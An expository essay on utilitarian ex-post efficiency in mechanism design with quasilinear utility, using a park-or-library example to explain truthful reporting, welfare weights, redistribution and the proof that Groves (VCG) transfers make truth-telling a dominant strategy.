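# Utilitarian ex-post efficiency in mechanism design with money: the definition, the planner's commitment and the transfers that achieve it

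## The setting: private values, money and a planner who must choose

Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies how to write rules for a collective decision when the people it affects know things that the rule-writer does not. A town may want to build the facility its residents value most, or a company may want to give a scarce resource to the division that would earn the most from it. In both cases the decision depends on what the options are worth to particular people, who may gain by misstating it.

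A decision rule is utilitarian ex-post efficient if, whatever people's private values turn out to be, it picks an option whose values add up to the largest total. "Utilitarian" refers to adding up the values. "Ex post" means that the rule must pass this test in every case, given everyone's true values, so a rule that does well on average but occasionally chooses badly does not qualify. Economists have worked out how a planner can meet this standard by paying or charging people amounts that depend on what they and others report. Their results hold within a particular model and depend heavily on its assumptions about money.

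### A park or a library

Ann, Ben and Cara live in a town with one vacant lot, on which the town can put either a park or a library. The two cost the same and the town has already set the money aside, so the choice depends only on what the residents would get out of each. In dollars, their values are:

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 30 |
| Cara | 10 | 15 |
| Sum | 60 | 55 |

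These are the amounts each resident would be willing to pay. Ben, for instance, would be as content with the library after paying 30 as with the park for free. The park's total is higher by 5, but a majority vote picks the library because Ben and Cara both prefer it. The ballots don't record that Cara prefers the library by only 5 while Ann prefers the park by 40.

Ann, Ben and Cara are *agents*, meaning people or firms whom the decision affects and who have private information about their own values. The *planner* sets the rules, collects the agents' reports and carries out the decision. The planner is not an agent, so the sum includes no value for the planner. The park and the library are the two *physical outcomes*, and x0 stands for whichever one the planner chooses.

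An agent's *type* is its private information, written t_i for agent i. A *type profile* t lists the types of all the agents. In the example, a type is a pair of numbers, and Ben's is 0 for the park and 30 for the library. Types can be much more detailed. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes a contractor whose type is an itemised table of costs, with 23 for one item and 41 for another, 64 in all.

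The *valuation* v_i(x0, t_i) is the worth in money of the physical outcome x0 to agent i when its type is t_i. The type is secret, but the standard model assumes that the function v_i is known, so anyone who learned an agent's type could work out what every outcome is worth to that agent (Narahari 2012, *The Quasilinear Environment*). Reporting a type therefore amounts to reporting a value for every outcome, and "Ben reports 40 for the library" is shorthand for Ben reporting a type for which the library is worth 40 to him.

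When agents share the cost of a project, each agent's valuation is their willingness to pay minus their share of the cost. Narahari gives the example of a public project that costs 50, which two agents will split equally if it goes ahead. Each agent is willing to pay either 20 or 60, so their valuation is either −5 or 35. If both are willing to pay only 20, the valuations sum to −10 and the project should not go ahead. If the cost shares were not subtracted, the sum would be 40 and the project would be built even though it costs 50.

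### What the model assumes about money

Besides choosing x0, the planner can move money. The *transfer* x_i is the amount that agent i receives, and a negative transfer is a payment by the agent. A full outcome consists of the physical outcome together with one transfer for each agent. Pram and Schipper write agent i's utility as

u_i = v_i(x0, t_i) + x_i

If the town builds the library and Ben pays 12, his utility is 30 − 12 = 18. Economists call this form *quasilinear utility* because it is linear in money, while the valuation can take any shape. Narahari also counts money received as positive, but Roth (2025), in the lecture slides *Auction Design*, subtracts a payment p_i, so the payment terms in Roth's formulas need their signs reversed to match the formula above.

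The formula assumes, among other things, that an extra dollar adds one unit of utility for every agent, under either outcome. Ann's 50 and Cara's 10 can therefore be meaningfully added, since both are measured in dollars. Moving a dollar from Ann to Ben also leaves the sum of their utilities unchanged. The model does not account for whether a dollar does more good in a poor household than in a rich one.

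The formula also makes the value of an outcome independent of wealth. Narahari's version adds agent i's initial money, m_i, as a separate term, but m_i is the same whatever the planner does, so it drops out of every comparison the agent makes. Ben would pay 30 to have the library instead of the park whether he had just inherited a house or just lost his job. The assumption is plainly false for many people and many decisions, though it may be a fair approximation when the sums are small relative to the agents' incomes. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, explicitly assumed that demand for the public good does not respond to income, and credited the economist Earl Thompson with pointing out the need for this assumption.

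A third assumption is that agents judge a gamble by its average result, so an agent with quasilinear utility is indifferent between 10 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 20 dollars or nothing. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey made this assumption for part of his analysis so that he could treat bidders as maximizing expected money gains, without allowing for any taste or distaste for gambling.

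Finally, agents can pay any sum. Pram and Schipper let each transfer be any real number, so nobody runs into a credit limit. A tenant who values the park at 50 but has only 20 in the bank does not fit the model, because the theory uses willingness to pay and assumes that agents are able to pay that much. Narahari does restrict the total, requiring transfers to sum to zero or less, because his agents have no outside source of funds.

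We also assume *private values*, meaning that an agent's valuation depends only on its own type. This is why v_i depends on t_i and on no other agent's type. Nothing Ben might learn about Ann or Cara would change what the library is worth to him. The assumption would fail if, say, only Cara had seen a survey showing that the lot floods every spring, because Ann's value of 50 for the park would then depend on Cara's information. Bidders' values for paintings or oil leases often depend on what other bidders know in this way. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) presents a model in which the winner's payoff may depend on other bidders' preferences and on the intrinsic qualities of the object.

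### Reports, lies and mechanisms

The planner sees only the agents' reports of their types. An *outcome function* f0 assigns a physical outcome f0(t) to every profile t of reported types. "Build whatever has the larger reported sum" and "build whatever two of the three prefer" are both outcome functions. A *mechanism* is an outcome function together with a transfer rule for each agent, which sets how much that agent receives or pays at each profile of reports. Roth defines it the same way, as a choice rule plus a payment rule, and notes that any such pair yields a mechanism. Most such mechanisms are bad. The planner announces the rules, the agents report, and the planner then carries out the resulting outcome and transfers.

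Suppose the planner adds up the reports, builds the option with the higher total and uses no money. If everyone is truthful, the park wins by 60 to 55 and Ben gets nothing he values. If Ben reports 40 for the library instead of 30, the library's reported total rises to 10 + 40 + 15 = 65 and it wins. Ben then gets a library worth 30 to him and pays nothing for the lie. Any report above 35 would have worked. The three residents together get a value of 55 instead of 60.

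Ann and Cara also have reason to exaggerate. Cara could bring about the same result alone by reporting anything above 20. If Ann suspected that Ben would say 40, she could report 60 for the park and make it win, 70 to 65. With no limit on reports, the agents could keep raising them indefinitely. Suppose the planner therefore requires every report to lie between 0 and 100. Each agent now does best to report 100 for the option it prefers and 0 for the other, so adding up the reports amounts to a majority vote. The park gets 100 from Ann, and the library gets 200 from Ben and Cara.

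Exaggerating to the limit is in this case a *dominant strategy*, which is a way of acting that is at least as good for an agent as any other, whatever the others do. What a planner would like is a mechanism in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy. In symbols, this requires for every agent i that

v_i(f0(t), t_i) + x_i(t) ≥ v_i(f0(t'), t_i) + x_i(t')

where t contains agent i's true type and any reports whatsoever from the others, and t' is the same profile with a different report from agent i. The left side is what the agent gets by being truthful, the right side what it gets by lying. With no transfers and reported values simply added up, Ben's situation violates the inequality, with 0 on the left and 30 on the right. Transfers can restore it, by making Ben pay for changing the result.

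Requiring a dominant strategy is demanding, but an example from Vickrey's paper shows the benefit. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so each bidder has to guess what the others will do. Vickrey worked out the case of N bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of its value, which is half against one rival and nine tenths against nine. This formula is best only if the bidder knows the number of rivals, has correct beliefs about how their values are distributed and expects them to follow the same formula. A bidder with a dominant strategy needs none of this. Its attitude to risk also matters little, because the strategy is best whatever the others do. The assumption of risk neutrality is therefore less important in this part of the theory than the other assumptions about money.

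With two options, truth-telling is easy to secure if the planner gives up on maximising the sum of values. An honest vote is a dominant strategy under majority rule, but in the example it leads to the library. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (1973–1975) covers rules that choose from a finite list of at least three outcomes, can select any of them and allow every possible strict ranking. Under such a rule, truth-telling is a dominant strategy only if the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed agent always gets its favourite (Novikov 2026, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*). The theorem does not apply to quasilinear utility, which rules out most rankings. Everyone prefers more money to less, and no agent has a favourite among full outcomes, since the same outcome with one more dollar would always be better. Narahari introduces the model as the most extensively studied environment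 in which the theorem does not hold.

So far agents have only reported types, but a planner could also run several rounds of bidding or use some other game. By the *revelation principle*, for any mechanism that gives every agent a dominant strategy, there is a mechanism that only asks for types and produces the same results, with truth-telling as a dominant strategy. The planner collects the types and plays for each agent the strategy that an agent of the reported type would have chosen in the original mechanism.

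### Where the setting came from

Novikov traces mechanism design to the work of Leonid Hurwicz between 1960 and 1973, which treated an economic institution as a system for exchanging messages. Three other economists, who encountered the same difficulty in different settings, developed the transfers that solve Ben's problem.

Vickrey considered a state agency that buys and sells a commodity in a market with too few traders for competition to work. To find the right price, the agency needs to know the true supply and demand curves, but the traders would rather understate them. Vickrey proposed that the agency buy and sell on terms that make it most profitable for each trader to report accurately, though he doubted that the scheme could be worth its cost to the treasury. In the same paper he proposed the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

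Clarke studied public goods, such as the park, which everyone shares. If the government taxes people in proportion to the demand they report, they understate it, and too little gets built. Clarke replaced the tax with a two-part charge that leaves people no reason to do so. Two years later Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied the same problem in an organization whose head allocates resources based on messages from unit managers. A manager who wants the best result for one unit may gain by sending false information, and Groves found compensation rules that remove this incentive. His result is somewhat weaker than dominance, because it shows that a manager does best by being truthful provided that the head and the other managers also follow their optimal strategies.

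## What the definition requires and what it leaves out

The *surplus* of a physical outcome is the sum of all the agents' valuations of it, leaving out transfers. In the town, the park has a surplus of 60 and the library a surplus of 55. An outcome function f0 is *utilitarian ex-post efficient* if, at every type profile t,

Σ v_i(f0(t), t_i) ≥ Σ v_i(x0, t_i) for every feasible x0

where both sums run over all the agents. The left side is the surplus of the outcome that the rule picks, and the right side is the surplus of any outcome that the planner could have picked instead. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, state the condition in essentially this form. Their version also covers planners and agents who have not thought of every outcome, but with a fixed and known list, such as a park and a library, it reduces to the line above.

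An efficient outcome function must choose an outcome with the highest surplus at every possible profile of values, including profiles that never occur. With the residents' actual values, the rule must pick the park, which has a surplus of 60. If Ben valued the library at 40 instead of 30, the library's surplus would be 65 and the rule would have to pick the library. If he valued it at exactly 35, the two buildings would tie at 60 and the rule could pick either. The rule "always build the park" makes the right choice for the actual values, but it is not efficient because it would also build the park if Ben's value were 40.

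The inequality contains no transfers, so efficiency is a property of the outcome function alone. The inequality uses true types, but the planner has only reports. An efficient outcome function can therefore still select the wrong building, as it did when Ben exaggerated his value for the library. For this reason, the lecture slides *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism* define a mechanism's efficiency by its equilibrium choice, measured by true valuations.

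### Judging a rule before or after the types are known

"Ex post" means judging the rule once the whole profile of types is known. *Ex ante*, nobody knows any type, and at the *interim* stage, each agent knows only its own. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare and in whether one recognizes incentive constraints, the limits that come from having to keep people truthful.

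Such concepts usually rest on *Pareto efficiency* instead of a sum. A rule is Pareto efficient if no other feasible rule would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The stage can then change the verdict. Suppose that only Ann and Ben live in the town, that no money can change hands, and that two cases are equally likely:

| | Case 1: park | Case 1: library | Case 2: park | Case 2: library |
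|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

A rule that builds the library in case 1 and the park in case 2 lets whoever cares less get their way. Once the case is known, switching to the park in case 1 would hurt Ben, and switching to the library in case 2 would hurt Ann, so the rule is Pareto efficient ex post. It is also efficient at the interim stage, because in this example each agent can tell from their own values which case has arisen. But it is not efficient ex ante, because both agents expect 20 from it and would expect 25 from the opposite rule, which builds the park in case 1 and the library in case 2.

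Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, give the general condition for a finite number of states. A rule is Pareto efficient ex ante if and only if it maximizes the weighted sum of payoffs in every state for a single list of positive weights, one for each player. Ex-post efficiency allows the list to differ between states. In the example, choosing the library in case 1 maximizes the weighted sum only if Ben's weight is at least 4/3 of Ann's, since Ann loses 40 and Ben gains 30. Choosing the park in case 2 does so only if Ann's weight is at least 4/3 of Ben's. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions, so a rule that makes both choices is not Pareto efficient ex ante.

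Utilitarian ex-post efficiency gives everyone a weight of 1 at every profile, so a rule that meets it also passes the ex-ante test. In the example, it selects the better rule, which chooses the park in case 1 and the library in case 2. The sums favor that choice by 50 to 40 in both cases.

The definition also ignores incentives. The outcome f0(t) must be at least as good as every feasible outcome, including those the planner could not reach while keeping agents truthful. Without money, it can be impossible for any truthful rule to meet this standard. Arieli and colleagues revisit a problem in which a planner hands out two indivisible objects without transfers and does not know how much each agent values them. When everyone prefers the same object, the best truthful rule uses lotteries to find out who wants it most. They show that these lotteries make the rule Pareto inefficient, although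 no truthful rule achieves a higher expected sum.

Maximizing expected surplus often leads to the same rule as the ex-post condition. Suppose the planner believes that Ben's value for the library is 30 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, and knows everything else. Always building the park yields an expected surplus of 60. Building the park when Ben's value is 30 and the library when it is 40 yields 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 65 = 61. The planner can choose separately for each profile, so choosing the outcome with the highest surplus at every profile also maximizes expected surplus, whatever the probabilities. The two conditions differ only at profiles with probability zero, where a planner who maximizes expected surplus can choose an inefficient outcome.

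The two standards can differ when the choice at one profile restricts the choice at another. If the town had to pour the foundations before hearing from Ben, it would have to make the same choice at both profiles. The park would be best, with 60 against an expected 57 for the library, but it would be the wrong choice whenever Ben's value turned out to be 40. Limits on transfers can also link profiles, since changing the outcome at one may alter what agents gain by lying at another. In those cases the planner has to weigh gains at one profile against losses at another, and the best choice depends on how likely each profile is. The ex-post rule needs no probabilities, so a planner with mistaken beliefs about the town can still carry it out.

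### What money does to the comparison

Without money, the library and the park are both Pareto efficient for Ann, Ben and Cara. Switching from the library to the park would make Ben worse off by 30 and Cara by 5, and switching back would make Ann worse off by 40. The park has the larger total surplus because Ann's gain exceeds the combined losses of Ben and Cara, but the Pareto criterion does not weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

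Once people can pay each other, the library is no longer Pareto efficient. Suppose the town is about to build it, and Ann offers Ben 32 and Cara 6 to accept the park instead. Ann ends up with 50 − 38 = 12 instead of 10, Ben with 32 instead of 30, and Cara with 10 + 6 = 16 instead of 15. All three gain, and their gains of 2, 2 and 1 add up to the difference of 5 in surplus. If the town were about to build the park, no such deal could switch it to the library, because Ann would want at least 40 to give up the park and Ben and Cara would together pay at most 35.

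With quasilinear utility and unlimited transfers, a full outcome is Pareto efficient if and only if its physical part maximizes the surplus. The planner counts here as a participant who gains every dollar that agents pay and loses every dollar that they receive.

To prove it, suppose first that x0 does not maximize the surplus, so that some other outcome y0 has a surplus larger by G > 0. Let the planner switch to y0 and change the transfer of each of the n agents from x_i to

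y_i = x_i + v_i(x0, t_i) − v_i(y0, t_i) + G/n

The two middle terms exactly compensate agent i for the switch, so each agent ends up better off by G/n. The compensation sums to −G over all agents and the G/n terms sum to G, so the planner pays out the same total as before. The original outcome was therefore not Pareto efficient.

Suppose instead that x0 does maximize the surplus. When we add up everyone's utility, including the planner's, the transfers cancel and the total equals the surplus. A change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would raise this total, which is already at its maximum, so no such change exists.

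According to the slides on the Groves mechanism, if the mechanism itself counts as a participant, all Pareto-efficient outcomes share the same choice and differ only in payments. If money left with the planner instead counts as lost, a Pareto-efficient outcome must also have transfers that sum to zero, and some authors reserve "ex-post efficient" for rules that meet both conditions.

The proof assumes that agents can pay any sum. If Ann had only 20 dollars, she could not compensate Ben for losing the library, and the library would be Pareto efficient despite its smaller surplus. Maximizing the surplus would still be sufficient for Pareto efficiency but no longer necessary. The lecture chapter *Public Goods and Private Goods* devotes a section to this distinction.

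The theorem also concerns deals that agents could make, whether or not they make them. If the town builds the park and nobody pays, Ben is worse off by 30 than with the library, even though Ann could have compensated him. Economists call this test of hypothetical compensation the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. In *Redistribution through Markets*, a working paper on markets with unequal participants, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) observe that the standard framework "forces" the planner to the one point on the Pareto frontier that this criterion selects.

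### Who ends up with the surplus

Since the definition contains no transfers, it is satisfied by any division of the gains. Here are the utilities when the town builds the park, under three sets of payments:

| | No payments | Ann pays Ben 32 and Cara 6 | Ben pays Ann 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 12 | 150 |
| Ben | 0 | 32 | −100 |
| Cara | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Sum | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three are equally efficient, including the one in which Ben hands 100 dollars to Ann for a park he has no use for.

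One can defend this indifference by saying that the choice of building and the division of money are separate matters. A planner who knows everyone's values and wants the worst-off resident to do as well as possible should still build the park, because payments could then give everyone 20. With the library, they could give everyone only 55/3, a little over 18. The same reasoning applies to any other view about who should get what, since however a smaller total is divided, a larger one can be divided so that everyone gets more.

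The argument holds only if the planner can set the transfers freely. A planner who doesn't know the agents' values must use the transfers to keep them truthful, and so can't also use them to divide the proceeds as the planner would like.

### Counting in dollars

"Utilitarian" normally means adding up well-being, but this definition adds up willingness to pay. The two differ when a dollar does more good for one person than for another. If two people would benefit equally from the library, but an extra dollar does half as much good for one of them, that person is willing to pay twice as much for it. An extra dollar tends to do less good for richer people, so the sum tends to favor what they want.

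If Ben is poor and a dollar does twice as much for him as for Ann or Cara, a planner who cares about well-being should count his values double. The park's total stays at 60, because Ben gets nothing from it, while the library's rises to 10 + 60 + 15 = 85, so the planner now builds the library. Any weight on Ben above 7/6 is enough to change the decision.

A multiplier of this kind is a *welfare weight*. With quasilinear utility, it can be read as the social value of giving that agent a dollar, as Dworczak (2024) explains in *Inequality and Market Design*. The unweighted sum sets every weight to 1, so a planner who uses it assumes that a dollar has the same social value whoever receives it.

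But the weights change which project is best only if money cannot move freely. The planner could build the park, charge Ann 40, and give 5 to Cara and 35 to Ben. Ann and Cara would be exactly as well off as with the library, and Ben would have 35 instead of 30. With Ben's weight at 2, the weighted total is 10 + 70 + 15 = 95, compared with 85 for the library. So a planner who cares most about Ben should build the park and pay Ben.

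This is a small case of the approach suggested by the second welfare theorem, which is to redistribute what people own and then let markets find the efficient allocation. Dworczak objects that the theorem fails when the planner lacks information. If the town pays 35 dollars to everyone who reports being poor and fond of libraries, many people will report this falsely. Ann may also refuse to join a scheme that takes 40 dollars from her. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour trace the theorem's failure in their model to these two constraints, truthfulness and voluntary participation. The planner then has to give up some surplus to shift money toward people who need it more.

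### When a planner should give up surplus

Governments often give up surplus to improve equity. Dworczak's examples include rent control, food stamps, free vaccines and lotteries for hiking permits. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) describe selling scarce public resources below the market price as a sacrifice of surplus that can improve equity.

Dworczak works out the simplest version, in which a planner sells a good to a large number of people, at most one unit each, and cannot see their welfare weights. It would be useless to ask for them. Someone's weight has no effect on what they want, so they would report whichever weight gets them the better deal. But the planner may know that people who would pay little for the good tend to be poorer, and can use that link to set the price. Dworczak scales willingness to pay so that it is spread evenly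 between 0 and 1, sets the average weight to 1, and returns all revenue to everyone in equal shares. If no level of willingness to pay goes with an expected weight above 2, a single price is optimal, and with a production cost of c per unit it satisfies

p = c + (1 − Λ(p))(1 − p)

where Λ(p) is the average weight of the people who buy at price p. If buyers have the same average weight as everyone else, Λ is 1 and the price equals the cost, which is the efficient price. If buyers have lower weights than average, the planner charges more than the cost and hands the profit out to everyone.

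Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, the good costs 25 dollars to make, and the weight falls linearly from 2 for people who would pay nothing to 0 for people who would pay 100. The formula gives a price of 50 dollars. The quarter of the population who value the good at between 25 and 50 dollars go without it, even though they value it above its cost. Surplus drops from about 28 dollars per person to 25. The weighted total rises from about 14 to about 17, because everyone, including those who buy nothing, receives 12.50 dollars from the profit.

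In the model, the case for weights is also weaker when people differ in willingness to pay mainly because of taste. Willingness to pay is then a poor guide to need, and even a planner who cares deeply about inequality should price the good close to its cost. Dworczak expects the link between willingness to pay and poverty to be strongest for expensive goods that meet basic needs, such as housing and health care, and a town lot fits that description less clearly.

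Rationing wastes more than a price does, and it takes greater inequality to justify it. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in the supplement to *Redistribution Through Markets*, explain why the threshold is a weight of twice the average. Suppose a planner buys from poor sellers whose costs are spread evenly upward from zero. At a price of $10, sellers with costs up to $10 sell and gain $5 each on average. If the planner raises the price to $12 but buys the same number of units, sellers with costs up to $12 apply, a lottery picks among them, and the average gain per sale rises to $6. The planner pays $2 more per unit but the sellers gain only $1 more, because the lottery sometimes picks a seller with a cost of $11 over one with a cost of $3. The change is worth making only if a dollar counts for more than twice as much in those sellers' hands as it does elsewhere.

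All of this depends on knowing how weights vary with willingness to pay, which choices alone cannot reveal. A person who gets 60 units of well-being from the library and 2 from each dollar behaves exactly like a person who gets 30 from the library and 1 from each dollar, because both will pay up to $30. In the published version of *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour treat both numbers as each agent's private information, and in the supplement they prove this model equivalent to one with a single willingness to pay and a welfare weight. Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution*, show that the features of the distribution the planner needs cannot be recovered from choice data. The weights have to come from other evidence or from a moral judgment, and a planner who distrusts both has some reason to keep the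 unweighted sum.

Keeping the utilitarian definition is not a neutral choice, though. Kang and Zheng (2019), in *Necessity of Auctions for Redistributive Optimality*, assume no welfare weights and look for every mechanism that is Pareto optimal at the interim stage, among those in which agents report truthfully and take part willingly and the budget balances. In their model, a planner allocates one item that everybody wants and one that nobody wants, such as a company headquarters and an oil pipeline terminal, among several cities that value money differently. Selling the headquarters to a city that cares less about money and paying a city that cares more to take the terminal can benefit both. The optimal mechanisms often treat a range of types alike, which means using lotteries when the cities are in symmetric positions. Always giving the headquarters to the city that would pay the most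 for it, and the terminal to the city that would accept the least money to take it, is therefore not optimal in general.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

A common reply is that the planner of one building or one market is the wrong person to fight poverty, because the tax system can do it more efficiently. The classic support is a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. If people differ only in their ability to earn, and their taste for goods does not depend on how much they work, a well-designed income tax is enough to reach the best outcome for any set of welfare weights, and distorting the market for a particular good adds nothing. In that model, rich people buy more health care only because they are rich, and the tax authority can already see their income.

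Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, examine how far this holds when people also differ in taste. They prove that goods markets should remain undistorted if three further conditions hold: taste does not change what an extra dollar of income is worth to a person, does not affect anyone's welfare weight, and is statistically independent of earning ability. They also find that dropping any one of these conditions gives the planner a reason to intervene in the goods market, even alongside an optimal income tax.

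Suppose some people with low incomes need a lot of health care and have to cut back on it to keep enough money for food. An extra dollar is worth more to them than to a healthy person with the same income. The planner cannot distinguish the two by income but can by what they buy. In a simplified model with a minimum level of other consumption, Doligalski and colleagues find that the planner should subsidize small amounts of the good and tax large amounts. Low earners who need the good receive the subsidy, and high earners who can afford to buy a lot pay the tax.

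*Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) also sets aside the Atkinson–Stiglitz benchmark when demand for a good is informative about consumers' welfare weights. In its setting, the planner cannot freely redistribute cash, and consumers can still buy on a private market.

The reply depends on conditions too strict for it to justify the unweighted sum everywhere, but it can be useful without holding exactly. A planner choosing between a park and a library learns very little about anyone's poverty from the reports and has only one decision with which to address it. The unweighted sum is a reasonable rule for that planner, provided that someone else is redistributing income. It is harder to defend for a housing authority whose applicants offer little mainly because they are poor. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour argue for redistributing through markets when income taxes fall short, for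 political or practical reasons, or when the local regulator's aims differ from the central government's. They do not claim that markets redistribute better than income taxes.

### When payments change what is efficient

A person's wealth can affect both how much society values giving them a dollar and how much they are willing to pay for things. Welfare weights account for the first effect while keeping utility quasilinear. When the stakes are large, transfers change willingness to pay, and the definition becomes less suitable because it assumes they don't.

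Suppose Ben would always give up a tenth of his money to have the library instead of the park. With 300 dollars he would pay 30, and the park wins by 60 to 55 as before. Now suppose Ann gives Ben 60 dollars, and she is rich enough that the gift doesn't change her own willingness to pay. Ben has 360 dollars and would pay 36, which raises the library's total to 61. The library is now the efficient building although nobody's tastes have changed, so which building maximizes the sum depends on who has paid whom.

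When bidders are quasilinear, the outcome of a single-object auction is Pareto efficient if and only if the bidder with the highest value wins, whatever anyone pays. *Efficient Ex Post Implementable Auctions and English Auctions* (Baisa and Burkett, 2018) drops quasilinearity and assumes that wealthier bidders want the object more. The bidder willing to pay the most can then win and still have reason to trade with a loser afterwards.

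When the auctioneer is selling, wealth effects are harmless. In one example, bidders get less from each extra dollar the more they have. Two bidders each start with 1,000 dollars. One would pay up to 503 for the object and the other up to 330, so the first wins an ascending auction at 330. Because the winner paid less than the object was worth, they feel richer and would now sell it only for 680 or more. The loser would still pay at most 330, so the two do not trade.

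When the auctioneer is buying, the same effect can work against efficiency. Suppose two bidders each own a unit, and each would need 1,014 dollars to part with it if they pooled what they know about its worth. Neither has all of that information during the auction, and the bidder with the more pessimistic information wins and sells its unit for 1,718 dollars. That bidder is now richer and would pay up to 1,368 dollars to get a unit back, while the loser would sell for anything above 1,014. Both would gain from a trade at 1,200 dollars, so the auction outcome was not Pareto efficient. Buying from the other bidder at the same price would have had the same problem, because the bidder who received the money would have valued a unit more than the other did.

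The example relies on each bidder's value depending on what the other knows. If values were private and preferences unchanged, the low-cost bidder would win and no such trade would remain. Baisa and Burkett prove that when this dependence is strong enough, no procurement auction without subsidies can be Pareto efficient, keep bidders truthful whatever the others know, and leave them free to stay out, all at once.

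## How Groves transfers make truth-telling pay

The planner needs honest reports to choose the efficient building, but simply adding them up gives people a reason to lie. Majority voting keeps people honest without payments when there are two options, but not when there are three.

### What voting cannot do

Suppose a swimming pool becomes a third candidate for the lot. Ann puts the park first and Ben puts the library first. Cara likes the pool best, then the library, then the park. Each resident has one vote, the option with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the park. If everyone votes honestly, each option gets one vote and the town builds the park, which Cara likes least. If Cara votes for the library instead, it wins two to one. With only two options, she could never have gained by voting against her favourite.

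Under another voting rule, the incentive to lie would only arise at different preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule accepts every strict ranking and can select each of three or more options, somebody gains by lying in at least one situation, as Cara does. The only exception is dictatorship, where the dictator gets their favourite by naming it and nobody else's report matters.

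Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) derives the result from a broader theorem about *game forms*. A game form lists the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not how much the players like the outcomes. Gibbard proved that a game form gives every player a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, only if one player settles the outcome alone or at most two outcomes are possible. Outside these two cases, the town therefore can't guarantee every voter a dominant strategy by replacing ballots with several rounds of voting or a budget of points to spread over the options. The theorem covers systems in which chance plays no role. Mark Satterthwaite published the voting result separately in 1975.

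The theorem doesn't apply to quasilinear utility because quasilinear utility rules out most rankings. Suppose the options are a park and a library, and Ben would give up 30 dollars to have the library instead of the park, however much money he has. That number determines how he ranks every combination of building and payment, so it is the only thing he could gain by lying about. The planner can set transfers that remove this gain.

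The theorem applies in full to a planner who may not use money if there are three or more physical outcomes and people's rankings of them are unrestricted.

### Paying each agent what the others get

The mechanism has three steps. Each agent reports a type, and t is now the profile of reports. The planner chooses f0(t), an outcome that maximizes the surplus according to those reports. The planner then gives each agent i the transfer

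x_i(t) = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(f0(t), t_j) + h_i(t_−i)

The sum runs over everyone except agent i, and t_−i is the list of the others' reports. The first term is the others' total reported value for the chosen outcome. The second term, h_i, can be any function of the others' reports alone. The whole transfer is called a *Groves transfer*, and a mechanism that picks the surplus-maximizing outcome and pays Groves transfers is a *VCG mechanism*, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, use "VCG mechanism" only for one particular choice of h_i, which Clarke introduced.

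The simplest choice is to set h_i to zero for everyone. If Ann, Ben and Cara report truthfully, the town builds the park. Ann receives the park's value to Ben and Cara, which is 0 + 10 = 10. Ben receives 50 + 10 = 60, and Cara receives 50 + 0 = 50. Each person's transfer plus their own value for the park gives them a utility of 60, which is the park's surplus.

Ben no longer gains from his earlier lie. If he reports 40 for the library, the town builds it, and it is worth 30 to him. But his transfer is now the library's value to Ann and Cara, 10 + 15 = 25, so his utility is 55 instead of the 60 he gets by telling the truth. His lie lowers the others' total value, and therefore his transfer, by 35, while he gains only 30 from getting the building he prefers.

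### The proof

To show that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, take any agent i with true type t_i, and let the others report anything they like, truthful or not. Call their reports t_−i. Suppose agent i reports some type r_i, which may or may not equal t_i, and let y0 = f0(r_i, t_−i) be the outcome that results. Agent i's utility is its valuation plus its transfer:

v_i(y0, t_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y0, t_j) + h_i(t_−i)

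The first term uses agent i's true type, because that determines how much the agent actually enjoys the outcome. The terms in the sum use the others' reports, because the planner calculates the transfer from those. Together, the first term and the sum are the surplus of y0 at the profile (t_i, t_−i), which combines agent i's true type with whatever the others said. Write S(y0) for this surplus. The agent's utility is then

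S(y0) + h_i(t_−i)

Agent i's report has no effect on h_i, so the agent can raise its payoff only by raising S(y0). If it reports truthfully, the planner chooses f0(t_i, t_−i), and by the definition of efficiency no other feasible outcome has a larger S. A lie also leads to a feasible outcome, so it can never leave the agent better off.

With the transfer, the agent's payoff equals the planner's objective, plus or minus an amount that the agent can't change. Jackson and colleagues explain that agents get everyone else's value as a payment and their own directly from the outcome.

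The argument allows the others to report anything, so truth-telling is best even when they lie. Suppose Ben reports 40 for the library, 10 more than his true value, so that it leads the park by 65 to 60. If Ann is honest, the town builds the library and her utility is 10 + (40 + 15) = 65. She could make the park win by reporting 60 for it, but her utility would then be only 50 + 10 = 60. It makes no difference to Ann that Ben exaggerated, since the planner pays her according to his report. His lie does leave the town with the wrong building.

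### Where the proof needs its assumptions

The argument uses efficiency only once, to ensure that the planner's choice maximizes S. The planner makes that choice at the profile (t_i, t_−i), where the other agents' reports may be false, so the outcome function has to be efficient at every profile of reports.

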